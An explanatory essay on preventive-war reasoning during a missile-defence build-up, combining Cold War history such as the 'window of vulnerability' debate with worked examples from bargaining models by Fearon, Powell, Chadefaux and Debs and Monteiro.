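# Preventive-War Reasoning While One Side Builds a Disarming Defence

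## What a closing window is, and how the case for striking early runs

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to fight on worse terms later, after power has shifted to its opponent. The opponent is not about to attack when the war begins. The idea is at least as old as Thucydides, who attributed the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. Nuclear weapons gave the idea a new form, because a state can now lose its security without losing territory or troops if an opponent finds a way to stop its missiles.

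Suppose one nuclear-armed state, the builder, starts to deploy a missile defence on that scale. The other state, the rival, can still get its missiles through for some years, but it may fear the years after. The builder may also fear waiting, because the rival will use the time to look for a way round the defence. Strategists call such a period a window. It is a window of opportunity for a state that can attack on better terms now than later, and a window of vulnerability for a state that is more exposed to attack during it than before or after.

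### Preventive war and preemptive attack

In a much-used account, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, the political scientist Jack Levy (1987) traces the preventive motive to leaders who see their state's military power and potential falling behind a rising adversary's and fear the consequences. Because the decline is relative, leaders of a growing state can have this motive too if its adversary is growing faster. Levy expects the motive to be stronger when the decline is faster, the eventual inferiority is greater, a future war is more likely, and the odds of winning now with acceptable losses are better. Its strength also depends on the leaders' attitude to risk, their hold on office, and the army's political influence. He prefers to speak of a preventive motive rather than of preventive wars as a type, because the motive contributes to wars that also have other causes.

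A preemptive attack is a first strike made in the belief that the other side is about to attack. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes a preemptive attacker, who wants to strike first instead of second, from a preventive attacker, who wants to fight sooner instead of later. A common reason for wanting to fight sooner is that an opponent may acquire a powerful new weapon, and RAND includes defensive capabilities as well as offensive ones.

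Israel has done both. In June 1967 it struck first after Egypt had massed forces in the Sinai and closed the Strait of Tiran. Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long without ruining its economy. Betts (2003), in an essay also called *Striking First*, judges that the evidence of a coming Arab attack was about as good as such evidence ever gets. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. That raid was preventive, because Israel feared a bomb that Iraq might build later and no Iraqi attack was in prospect that year.

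The Bush administration described the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preemption, but RAND and Betts both class it as a preventive war. The administration's own 2002 strategy document claimed a right to act while the time and place of the enemy's attack remained uncertain. This describes prevention, because a preemptor believes that the attack is coming very soon. Keller and Mitchell, in *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*, describe how officials used "preemptive" and "preventive" almost interchangeably, and argue that this made a preventive war seem more respectable by associating it with self-defence.

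International law treats a truly preemptive attack as self-defence, a right that Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognises. It usually does not treat a preventive attack as self-defence, although Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, interprets the right broadly enough to call such an attack "legal enough".

A state can also have both motives at once. It may have worried for years about a shift in power and then, in a crisis, come to believe that its opponent will attack within days. Levy regards that combination as particularly destabilising.

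### How a strike and a defence together could disarm a state

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which Ronald Reagan appointed to review American nuclear forces, said Soviet leaders should have no doubt that an attack on the West would leave them far worse off than if they had never started it. The threat works only if enough weapons survive a first strike, so nuclear states hide missiles in submarines, keep bombers on alert, and put land-based missiles in hardened silos or on trucks.

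An attacker can reduce the retaliation by destroying warheads on the ground before launch and by intercepting them in flight, but either method alone may not be enough. Suppose the rival has 500 warheads and the builder's defence can stop 60. If the rival attacks with everything, 440 get through and the defence hardly matters. If the builder strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the force, the rival has 50 warheads left and must fire them late, through damaged communications and without a coordinated plan. Strategists call this a ragged retaliation, and the same defence might be able to stop all of it.

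A state has a disarming capability if it can destroy or intercept so much of an opponent's force that retaliation no longer deters. First-strike stability is the opposite condition, in which neither side gains enough by striking first in a crisis to be tempted to do so. The example also shows that a partial defence can worry a rival more than its modest performance seems to warrant, because it is most useful to the side that has already struck.

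### Two windows in one transition

A large missile defence takes years to build. The defensive transition is the period from the start of deployment until the defence works as intended. American writers used the term in the 1980s when they discussed the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a nationwide missile shield. An invented timeline shows how the transition can tempt both sides.

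| Year | The builder | The rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Starts to deploy sensors and interceptors | Orders mobile missiles, extra warheads and decoys |
| 2034 | Has half a defence, which would fail against a full attack but might stop a ragged retaliation | Still depends on its old missiles |
| 2036 | Has a defence that works as intended | Still depends on its old missiles |
| 2038 | Loses its advantage | Has new forces in service that can get through |

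The rival's window runs from 2030 to 2036, after which its full force can no longer penetrate the defence. The rival cannot be certain that its new forces will arrive in 2038 or that they will work. The builder's window runs from 2034, when a first strike backed by half a defence begins to look feasible, to 2038, when the rival has adapted. Both windows are open from 2034 to 2036.

The dates are made up, but the eight-year gap between ordering a new force and fielding it has a precedent. The Soviet Union began work on the Topol, a truck-mounted missile, in 1977 and deployed it from 1985. A rival that could adapt in four years would leave the builder with no window and would have much less reason to fear its own window closing.

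Rivals have adapted before. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile to ensure they could overwhelm any large defence. They kept doing so after agreeing in 1972 to limit themselves to 100 interceptors each, and by the end of the Cold War each had deployed about 10,000 strategic ballistic missile warheads. It adds that when accurate American missiles later endangered Soviet and Chinese silos, both countries moved a good part of their land-based missiles onto mobile launchers. The Soviet move was partly foresight, since work on the Topol started nine years before the accurate American MX missile entered service.

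The United States has worried about being in the position the rival faces in 2036. In 1983 the President's Commission on Strategic Forces considered what would happen if the Soviet Union suddenly broke out of the 1972 treaty and deployed missile defences "before other compensating steps could be taken". The Commission proposed keeping a large missile in production rather than attacking the defences early. The missile could carry enough warheads and decoys to penetrate such defences, and the Commission wanted it partly in the hope of deterring the Soviet Union from deploying them.

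Levy thinks two states can feel the preventive motive against each other at once, though other scholars had treated it as a one-way incentive. His possible examples include the Franco-Prussian War, in which France feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms, and the Russo-Japanese War, in which a rising Japan may have feared the completion of Russia's railway in Manchuria. He explains such cases by a mistaken assessment on at least one side, or by the two states measuring power on different scales, one global and one regional. A defensive transition can give both states the motive without either condition. In the timeline above, both governments could read the same intelligence correctly and both could see a deadline, because the rival is about to lose its deterrent and the builder is about to lose the advantage it has just gained.

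Writers on Reagan's plan disagreed about how dangerous the transition to defence would be. The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* favoured early, partial defences and argued that they would discourage destabilising Soviet behaviour. A technical study, *Strategic defenses and the transition to assured survival*, also found a route to a full defence that gave neither superpower a great incentive to strike first, provided the defences themselves were highly survivable.

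### The "window of vulnerability"

The phrase came from an American debate of the late 1970s in which missile defence played little part. From 1974 the Soviet Union deployed land-based missiles that each carried several independently aimed warheads. By the end of the decade, American analysts often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able, in theory, to destroy about 90 percent of American land-based missiles with as few as 210 of its 1,400 missiles.

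American submarines and bombers would have survived such a strike and could have devastated Soviet cities. The alarmed side in the debate replied that only land-based missiles could destroy Soviet silos, so a president who had lost them could retaliate only against cities. The president would hold back, they argued, because the Soviet Union had enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, dates the feared window from the early 1980s, when accurate Soviet missiles would arrive, to the middle or late 1980s, when new American missiles would. The alarmed side feared Soviet pressure during those years as much as an actual attack.

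Paul Nitze, a former senior official, was among the most prominent people to give the warning. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, describes the published charts in which he predicted an immense Soviet lead in throw-weight, the payload that a missile force can lift. The Committee on the Present Danger, a group of hawkish experts founded in 1976, made the same argument. It also pushed for an outside review of the intelligence on Soviet missiles, and the resulting panel, Team B, erred towards the worst case when it estimated the missiles' accuracy, as von Hippel recounts.

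Reagan's 1983 Scowcroft Commission, named after its chairman, Brent Scowcroft, agreed that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos. But it refused to judge the silos "in isolation", because a large American force would survive whichever way Soviet planners timed an attack. Soviet submarines close to the coast could hit bomber bases quickly, whereas the land-based missiles that could destroy silos took longer to arrive. If the planners launched both at the same moment, nuclear weapons would explode on the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before the silos were hit, and the United States could fire its land-based missiles in between. If they delayed the submarine launch so that everything landed together, most of the alert bombers would have taken off on warning of the first launch.

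The Scowcroft Commission still considered the Soviet advantage in silo-killing missiles destabilising. It recommended a small single-warhead missile for the long run and, for the time being, putting 100 new MX missiles in the existing silos whose vulnerability had caused the alarm. Reagan endorsed the recommendations on 19 April 1983, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode.

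Soviet records later showed that the Commission had reached a sound conclusion from a false estimate. American intelligence had estimated that half the warheads on the improved Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners' own figure, which Podvig found in the papers of the Soviet official Vitalii Kataev, was 350 to 400 metres. The error was less than 200 metres, but it was decisive against hardened silos, and the window it suggested did not exist. In 1991 the Soviet force only just reached the silo-killing capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier.

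### The argument in five premises

The case for striking early depends on five premises. They appear here from the rival's side.

1. A large shift in power is coming. The defence will work, and it will take away most of the rival's ability to retaliate.
2. The side that gains will exploit it, through attack or through threats that the rival can no longer resist.
3. An attack now would succeed at a bearable cost.
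4. No peaceful remedy will do, whether a treaty, an ally or a new missile that can penetrate the defence.
5. The evidence for all this is good enough to act on.

The builder's argument for striking early has the same form. The builder expects the balance to shift when the rival recovers its deterrent, fears what the rival will do once it is safe again, and believes a first strike is bearable because the defence will intercept most of the retaliation.

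The argument works only if every premise is true. If a government gave each of the first four an 80 percent chance of being true, and the four were independent, the chance of all four being true would be about 41 percent. They are not really independent, since a rival that believes the builder is hostile will also doubt that the builder would honour a treaty, but the calculation shows how much less likely the whole argument can be than any one of its premises.

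Simple algebra shows the tension between premises two and three. Let *C* be the expected loss from striking now, *L* the loss to the rival if the builder later exploits its advantage, and *p* the chance that it will. Striking is worthwhile only if *C* is smaller than *p* × *L*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*. Betts rests his general case against preventive war on the same asymmetry, that the losses from starting a war are certain while the chance that the enemy would have attacked is always below 100 percent. If *C* is half of *L*, the attacker must think exploitation more likely than not. A rival that attacks a builder whose nuclear forces are intact faces a *C* close to *L*, so it must be nearly certain that the builder would exploit its advantage. The defence promises to make *C* small for the builder, so a much weaker suspicion would be enough for the builder to strike.

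One way to reduce the harm of striking early is a limited preventive strike, which attacks a weapons programme or a partly built system without aiming for a general war. Gray, who defends preventive war as sometimes necessary, prefers a raid to an invasion. A strike on a missile defence might target radars, interceptor sites or satellites. But the side building the defence decides whether the war stays limited.

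Levy names alliances and rebuilding a state's own strength as the main peaceful alternatives to preventive war, but suspects that great powers hesitate to trust allies with their long-term security. Gray is impatient with appeals for more diplomacy, which he thinks often serve only to stall. His test for preventive war is whether other instruments can be expected to fail, so a rival with a workable plan to adapt would not meet it.

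The sharpest disagreement is over how certain a government must be before it strikes. Betts argues that a government can almost never know that war is inevitable, because conflicts often cool and enemies sometimes become allies. Gray answers that demanding perfect knowledge would rule out preventive action, and that intelligence need only be "good enough". How good it must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The estimates behind the window of vulnerability would have been a terrible basis for a war, even though they were the considered view of a large, well-funded intelligence service.

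No single kind of evidence can test the whole argument. Bargaining theory bears on whether the builder will exploit its gain and whether a treaty could stop it, because it deals with the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. Nuclear exchange models bear on the size of the shift and the losses from attacking now. Government archives record what leaders believed about their opponents and how confident they were, while statistics on past wars and strikes give a rough idea of how often decline leads to war and how often an early attack achieves its purpose. The reactions of Russia and China to actual missile defence programmes are the best guide to whether a rival finds an alternative to attacking. War games can show how people reason when they are told that a shift is coming, but they are not evidence that a shift is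 actually coming.

The archives are also limited because they show would-be attackers in the builder's position, stronger than their targets but losing their advantage. This was true of the United States in 1950, when some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union, and of the Soviet Union in 1969, when it considered striking China's nuclear programme. A rival about to be disarmed would have to attack a state at least as strong as itself, and Levy explains the rarity of preventive attacks by weaker states by their poor chances of victory. He offers Pearl Harbor as a possible exception, since Japan may have attacked in part to secure its regional superiority before the opportunity vanished. Restraint in 1950 and 1969 is therefore only indirect evidence about the rival, which would have worse odds than either of those governments and more to lose by waiting.

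## Bargaining theory: when a coming loss of power makes war pay

A state can expect to lose power and still have no good reason to fight. War destroys things both sides could have kept, so both would be better off with a deal that matched the war's likely result. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon calls this the central puzzle about war. He argues that a full explanation must show what stopped the two sides from reaching such a deal, not just why fighting looked attractive.

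In his example, two players divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31. Unequal odds worsen the weaker player's deal but do not by themselves lead to war, because a range of possible deals remains. If one player's chance of winning rose to 80 percent, that player would insist on at least $60, and the weaker player, for whom fighting would now be worth nothing, would still gain by accepting the rest.

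### The promise a rising state cannot make

A commitment problem arises when the balance of power is about to shift. A declining state that could win a good deal today knows that its opponent will demand a new one after the shift. The rising state would gladly promise not to, since it does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise.

In Fearon's version, both governments know the odds and would like to avoid the costs of fighting, and neither acts out of hatred. The declining state goes to war, even if it expects no attack, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger.

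Fearon illustrates this with 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without ever attacking Germany or Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Austria could not have enforced the promise after the balance of power had shifted. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, so Fearon thinks the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but was not the only cause.

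### The inequality

Suppose everything the two states dispute is worth 1 each year. Receiving 1 next year is worth *d* today, where *d* is the discount factor, so the whole stream starting this year is worth 1/(1 − *d*). Let *p* be the declining state's chance of winning a war now, and *p* − *D* its chance from next year on. (The earlier section used *p* for the chance that the builder exploits its advantage, which is called *q* below.) A war means a one-time loss of *c* for the declining state, and the winner keeps the whole prize permanently.

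If the declining state fights now, it can expect

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

If it waits a year and then fights, it can expect (*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*. The rising state knows this, and from next year on it will offer just enough to match that figure and no more. The best it can do today is to hand over the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. So the most the declining state can get by staying at peace is

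1 + *d*[(*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

War pays when the first expression is larger than the second. Collecting terms, this happens when

*D* > (1 − *d*)[1 − *p* + *c*(1 − *d*)]/*d*.

This is Fearon's condition, written from the declining state's side.

Take *p* = 0.5, *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 2. The future stream is worth 10, so fighting now is worth 5 − 2 = 3, and peace is worth at most 3.7 − 9*D*. If the declining state's odds will fall by 5 points, peace is worth up to 3.25 and the state can be bought off. If they will fall by 20 points, peace is worth at most 1.9 and it attacks. The break-even point is a fall of 7.8 points.

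That shift is small partly because Fearon's model has the rising state make take-it-or-leave-it demands, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a more general condition by letting the rising state give away as much as it credibly can, which is everything except what it could seize by force. Bargaining must then break down if the rising state's gain in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, meaning the part of the prize left after each side has received what it could get by fighting.

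Suppose the rising state's war cost is also 2. Each side could then secure 3 by fighting, and the surplus is 10 − 6 = 4. Next year the rising state could secure 3 + 10*D*. Powell's condition is 0.9(3 + 10*D*) − 3 > 4, which holds only if the fall exceeds about 48 points. So in this example a fall of less than 8 points never leads to war, and a fall of more than about 48 always does. In between, the outcome depends on how generous the rising state will be once it is stronger. A declining state that expects a fair share of the savings from peace can tolerate a far larger loss of power than one that expects only what it could secure by fighting.

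### Nuclear retaliation and the fear of being disarmed

A war cost of 2 is a fifth of the prize's value. Nuclear retaliation would be far worse, so we set *c* = 20, twice the prize's value.

With *c* = 20, no value of *D* makes war better than peace, even though the inequality gives a threshold of about 28 points. The inequality assumes that the declining state would be prepared to fight next year, and at this value of *c* it would not be. Fighting is worth 5 − 20 = −15 today and even less later, while giving up the entire prize without a fight is worth zero, so the declining state would rather concede. Even certain victory would be worth only 10 − 20 = −10. War stops being worthwhile in this example once *c* reaches 4, because the declining state can always have at least this year's prize, worth 1, by staying at peace.

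This is bargaining theory's strongest result against preventive war between nuclear powers. It depends on the assumption that the worst possible payoff from peace is zero.

A state that loses its deterrent may fear more than losing disputes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what foreign governments might fear if the United States gained a decisive military advantage through AI. At the extreme, they might fear that the United States would threaten their countries' survival, which the paper calls "trampling". A government with that fear might consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking.

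Let *K* be the loss a state suffers if it is disarmed and then trampled. Assume the loss comes next year, and that by then the state has no chance of winning a war. Peace is now worth 1 − 0.9*K*, because even if the state gets the whole of this year's prize, it suffers the loss next year. War is still worth −15. War therefore pays if *K* is larger than 16/0.9, or about 17.8, which means being disarmed is nearly as bad as suffering nuclear retaliation. If *K* is above 20, the state would even fight next year rather than submit. Its threat to fight later is then believable, and a smaller loss of power can be enough to make war pay. The 28-point threshold, which was meaningless before, becomes correct when *K* is very large.

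The calculation so far assumes that a state avoids *K* by attacking, whether it wins or loses. But a state that attacks and loses would probably be disarmed anyway, by an enemy that now has a reason for revenge. If losing also brings *K*, war is worth −15 − 0.5*K*, and attacking makes sense only if *K* exceeds 40, twice the harm of the retaliation.

It also matters how sure the state is that *K* will happen. Patell and Guest point out that a government may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether its opponent is on course to get one, and whether the opponent would use it to harm others. Let *q* be the chance that all three are true. Peace is then worth 1 − 0.9*qK*. At even odds of winning, *q* must be above 56 percent for war to be the better choice, however terrible *K* is, because attacking brings on the same catastrophe half the time. So the argument that any risk is worth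 taking to avoid annihilation fails even if avoiding annihilation is all that matters.

### Why speed matters

The rising state has difficulty averting war because it can hand over only one year's prize before the balance shifts. If the shift takes longer, it can make concessions over several years.

If *c* is again 2 and the declining state's odds fall by 24 points all at once, that state does better by fighting, under Fearon's assumptions. If the odds instead fall by 6 points a year for four years, the rising state can keep the peace with the following payments.

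| Year | Declining state's odds of winning | Share of that year's prize it must receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 84% |
| 2 | 44% | 78% |
| 3 | 38% | 72% |
| 4 | 32% | 66% |
| 5 onwards | 26% | 6% |

Together the payments are worth 3 in today's terms, exactly what the declining state could expect from fighting in the first year. They do not depend on a long-term promise, because the rising state makes each one while its opponent can still do it serious harm. They are large, though, since a 30 percent share would have been enough to keep the peace if the odds had stayed at 50 percent. A three-year shift would be too fast, since 8 points a year is just over the threshold.

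Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, describe the same process from the rising state's side. When the two sides can adjust piece by piece, the rising state extracts a series of small concessions and never has to fight. A longer shift makes this easier. Monthly talks during a one-year shift would achieve little, since the rising state would still have only a year's worth of the prize to give, however often the two sides met.

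Slow shifts in power can also lead to war. With *d* = 0.99 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold drops to about half a point a year, because a very patient state gives little weight to a single year's prize. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analyses shifts over many periods and finds that relatively slow ones can cause war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay.

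A shift can also be much faster than a year. Fearon compares two states with a large first-strike advantage to gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. Powell shows that this is the same commitment problem over a much shorter time, because a state that keeps talking gives the other side the chance to strike. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, very patient states can find no stable bargain once striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. A preventive motive that has been manageable for years can therefore become acute in a crisis.

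Missile defence could change the odds steadily or in jumps. Interceptors arrive a few at a time, but the defence may be of little use until the sensors and the software that directs the interceptors work together. Powell discusses a similar difference in bargaining over land. States can trade territory peacefully as long as each piece changes the military balance only a little, but bargaining can fail over a mountain pass or a river, where a small concession changes that balance a great deal.

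### The rival facing a defence

In the earlier section's invented timeline, the rival has six years, from 2030 to 2036, before the defence works. If its odds fell steadily over that time, they could drop by about 46 points without making war worthwhile, even at *c* = 2. This is an upper limit, because the builder would have to give up nearly everything in dispute during the first year, and a government paying for a huge defence to gain an advantage is unlikely to do that. Still, it shows that the rival's danger lies less in the size of the shift than in a sudden breakthrough or a builder that refuses to make concessions.

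The rival's real war cost is much closer to 20, because the builder's own nuclear weapons are intact. The chance *p* that an attack would save the rival's deterrent, by stopping the defence for good, is also less than even. If *p* is one in five and a failed attack leaves the rival disarmed, attacking can make sense only if the rival is at least 89 percent sure that the builder would otherwise trample it, and at 89 percent *K* would have to be extremely large. If *p* is one in ten, no value of *K* is high enough, because an attack brings on the catastrophe at once nine times out of ten, while waiting postpones it by a year.

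The case for a limited strike on radars or interceptor sites depends almost entirely on the rival's estimate of the chance that it would lead to nuclear retaliation. If the rival put that chance at only one in ten and ignored the strike's other costs, the expected cost would be 2 instead of 20, and the eight-point threshold would apply again.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, which is a further reason to expect restraint in the case of AI. This reason does not apply to missile defence, which rivals would not see as harmless, but the builder's nuclear weapons are as good a reason for caution in both cases.

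Patell and Guest think it would be very hard for the builder to reassure the rival with a promise if everybody is certain that the advantage is coming. Breaking a public promise damages a state's reputation, but the damage may look trivial beside the gains from dominance, and the leaders who made the promise may have left office or changed their minds by then. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the advantage is temporary, because a promise then has to hold only until the weaker side recovers. In the timeline, the finished defence would give the builder only two years of dominance, from 2036 to 2038, if the rival's new missiles arrive on time.

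The builder also has a choice about the defence itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting the sources of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. The model above leaves out this choice and treats the shift in power as outside the builder's control. In Debs and Monteiro's work, which Monteiro summarises in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, peace always prevails when the shift comes from a military investment that the other side can see perfectly.

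### The builder whose lead is temporary

The builder also faces a decline. In the timeline, a first strike backed by a half-built defence begins to look feasible in 2034, and the defence is finished in 2036. The builder's advantage ends in 2038, when the rival's new forces enter service. As that date approaches, the builder becomes the state that expects to lose power, and the rival cannot credibly promise to stay weak.

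Suppose the builder has an 80 percent chance of winning while its lead lasts. War is then worth 8 − *c*, where *c* is the builder's loss from retaliation. Once the rival has recovered, *c* returns to 20 and the builder can no longer threaten war. If the builder expected to lose the whole prize from then on, peace would be worth at most 1, and the builder would attack if its defence reduced *c* from 20 to below 7.

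That is too pessimistic, because the rival would not be able to threaten war either. The two states would deter each other again, as they did before the defence. If the builder expected to keep half the prize under those conditions, peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and war would be better only if *c* was below 2.5. The defence would have to remove seven-eighths of the harm. Stopping seven-eighths of the warheads might not be enough, because the rest could still destroy the largest cities.

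So the builder has the stronger motive, but only if its defence works extremely well against a weakened force and it regards the old balance as intolerable. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar ranking for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks). They judge preventive war unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on the technology than to prevent one.

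Powell identifies another motive for war, one that does not require a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war to paying forever. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. The builder of a defence and its rival could come to think this way during an endless contest between interceptors and missiles. But if very patient states spend 5 percent of their combined resources on deterring each other, and neither gains by attacking first, war is the better option only if it destroys less than 5 percent of those resources, and a nuclear war would destroy more.

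### If war does not settle the matter

These calculations all assume that the winner keeps the prize forever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev consider this a serious gap in the theory. They argue that if a commitment problem caused the war, the fighting must somehow remove it, and the usual models achieve this only by eliminating one side. But of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended short of total military victory. In their own model, fighting can eventually make peace possible by destroying so much that neither side has enough to gain by continuing. Both sides may end up worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start.

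A temporary victory is worth much less than a permanent one. In the earlier example with *c* = 2 and a 20-point fall in the odds, fighting for a permanent victory is worth 3 and peace at most 1.9. If winning secures the prize for only five years, after which the opponent rebuilds and the decline happens anyway, fighting is worth about 0.3 and the declining state should stay at peace. Victory would have to last at least 14 years to justify the war. A rival considering bombing radars would need to know how quickly the builder could replace them, and a builder considering destroying missiles would need to know the same about the rival.

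### If the two sides disagree about the odds

Fearon's other main explanation for war is private information. In the $100 game, two players who are both certain of winning each value war at $80, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Talking may not help, because each has a reason to bluff or to hide its plans. His example is Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more than Russia about both armies, but to prove its strength it would have had to reveal how it meant to fight.

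Missile defence creates the same problem. The builder may exaggerate its system's capabilities to win concessions, or understate them to avoid provoking an attack, and the rival has a strong incentive to conceal its countermeasures. No test can reproduce a full nuclear attack, so even the builder may not know how well the system works.

Doubt about the future shift, however, favours waiting. In the example with *c* = 2, a 20-point fall with a one-in-three chance of happening is an expected fall of 6.7 points, which is below the threshold. But better information can also make war more likely. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because, as it became more confident about what Hitler wanted, it learned that it was facing an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. A convincing test of a defence could have a similar effect on a rival that had been hoping the system would fail.

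### If leaders and their countries want different things

A state is made up of people with different interests. The leaders who order a war may escape most of the harm it does, and Powell shows that a struggle for power at home can cause a war that neither country as a whole wants.

In his model, a ruling faction must share the country's wealth with its domestic opponents, and winning a war improves its chances of staying in office. Suppose the faction has an even chance of keeping power in peacetime and a 90 percent chance after a victory, and whichever faction is out of power gets a tenth of the country's wealth. Suppose also that a war would have even odds and destroy a fifth of what the two countries are fighting over. The other country would then concede up to 60 percent of the disputed wealth to avoid war. But the ruling faction needs about 66 percent to prefer peace, because peace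 also puts its hold on power at risk. The two countries therefore reach no deal, although many deals would be better for the ruling faction's country than fighting.

This makes the earlier results less reassuring, because insecure leaders may fight over a shift that their country could easily tolerate. The prospect of nuclear war narrows the gap between leaders and country again. If the war destroyed nine-tenths of the wealth in dispute, the same faction would accept any deal that gave its country more than about 8 percent.

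## Models in which the build-up is chosen, hidden or negotiable

The calculations in the previous section leave out the builder's choices. A government can build a missile defence slowly, hide its progress or trade away part of the system, and its rival can respond to each of these choices before deciding whether to attack.

### Bargaining over power itself

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) starts from a two-period game close to Fearon's. In each period one state proposes a division of a territory, and the other accepts it or goes to war. If the proposer's odds of winning will improve sharply between the periods, no division can prevent war, because of the commitment problem.

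Chadefaux then makes one change, letting each offer cover military resources as well as territory. The resources a state holds after the first period determine its odds in the second. War never happens in this version, however large or fast the shift would have been. The rising state gives up enough ships, missiles or forward bases today that it will be too weak to demand much more tomorrow, so it does not have to promise restraint. A shift in power therefore does not explain war by itself, because something must also have stopped the two sides from bargaining over the shift.

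States have made such bargains. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the United States, which had announced that it would build a navy second to none, accepted limits along with Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The deal involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept his fleet at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The Cuban missile crisis is the closest of Chadefaux's cases to a half-built defence. The Soviet Union's bargaining power would have jumped once its missiles in Cuba became operational, and the two sides negotiated over the missiles themselves.

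Chadefaux suspects there are many more cases, because a government that expects trouble may never begin the build-up. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since governments leave little evidence of why they didn't begin a build-up.

He also lists reasons why bargaining over power can fail, and most of them apply to missile defence. One is that some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided neatly. A builder can give up some interceptors, but its sensor network may either be able to handle a ragged retaliation or not. The builder then has to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that the builder itself has reason to fear the rival.

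Other countries also complicate the bargain, because a state that disarms to satisfy one opponent is weaker against the rest. A builder that faces both a large nuclear power and a small one may therefore refuse a limit that would leave it exposed to the small one. Leaders who accept a limit can also face a severe backlash at home. Many in the Japanese army and on the political right regarded the London naval agreement of 1930 as treason, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose government had signed it, was the target of an assassination attempt that year.

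Bargaining is harder still when the source of power is valuable in itself, as territory and economic growth are. The rising state then has to give up something it wants today, and it may refuse if it cares less about the future than the declining state does. A state building a defence could stop making interceptors without much harm to its economy, but it would find it harder to give up a general technological lead that would let it resume later.

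Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, are more pessimistic than Chadefaux, mostly because they disagree with him about verification. They point out that if a state hands over territory or other resources before it acquires a powerful new technology, the shift is still coming, so its opponent will soon demand more. If the technology matters enough to cause war, these concessions would threaten the survival of the state making them. The two sides would have to trade away the technology itself, and Bas and Coe assume they cannot because neither can monitor the other well enough to catch cheating.

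### Hidden investment and mistaken wars

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study preventive war under imperfect monitoring. One state, the investor, decides whether to pay for a military programme that will make it stronger in the next period. The other, the watcher, either detects the programme or sees nothing, and then decides whether to attack before the programme matures.

If detection is certain, the investor knows that building will bring an attack, so it does not build and peace holds. If the programme might escape notice, the investor is tempted to finish it and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this, so it is no longer reassured when it sees no sign of a programme. It sometimes attacks without evidence, including in cases where the investor has built nothing. In Debs and Monteiro's explanation of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Iraq could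 not commit itself to staying without nuclear weapons, and the United States could not be sure that Iraq had no programme.

Their appendix gives the exact probabilities. Let *G* be what the finished programme would take from the watcher, *W* the value a war now would destroy, *k* the cost of the programme and *s* the chance of detection. Both sides must be somewhat unpredictable, since either would exploit an opponent whose move it could foresee. If *r* is the chance that a watcher who has seen nothing holds back, the investor is indifferent between building and not building when

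*k* = (1 − *s*) × *r* × *G*.

The watcher is indifferent when its belief that the investor has built something, after seeing nothing, equals *W*/*G*. With *G* = 10, *W* = 4 and *k* = 2, that belief is 40 percent, and the model gives these results:

| Chance of detection | Chance that the investor builds | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47% | 76% | 51% |
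| 50% | 57% | 71% | 36% |
| 75% | 73% | 64% | 9% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% | None |

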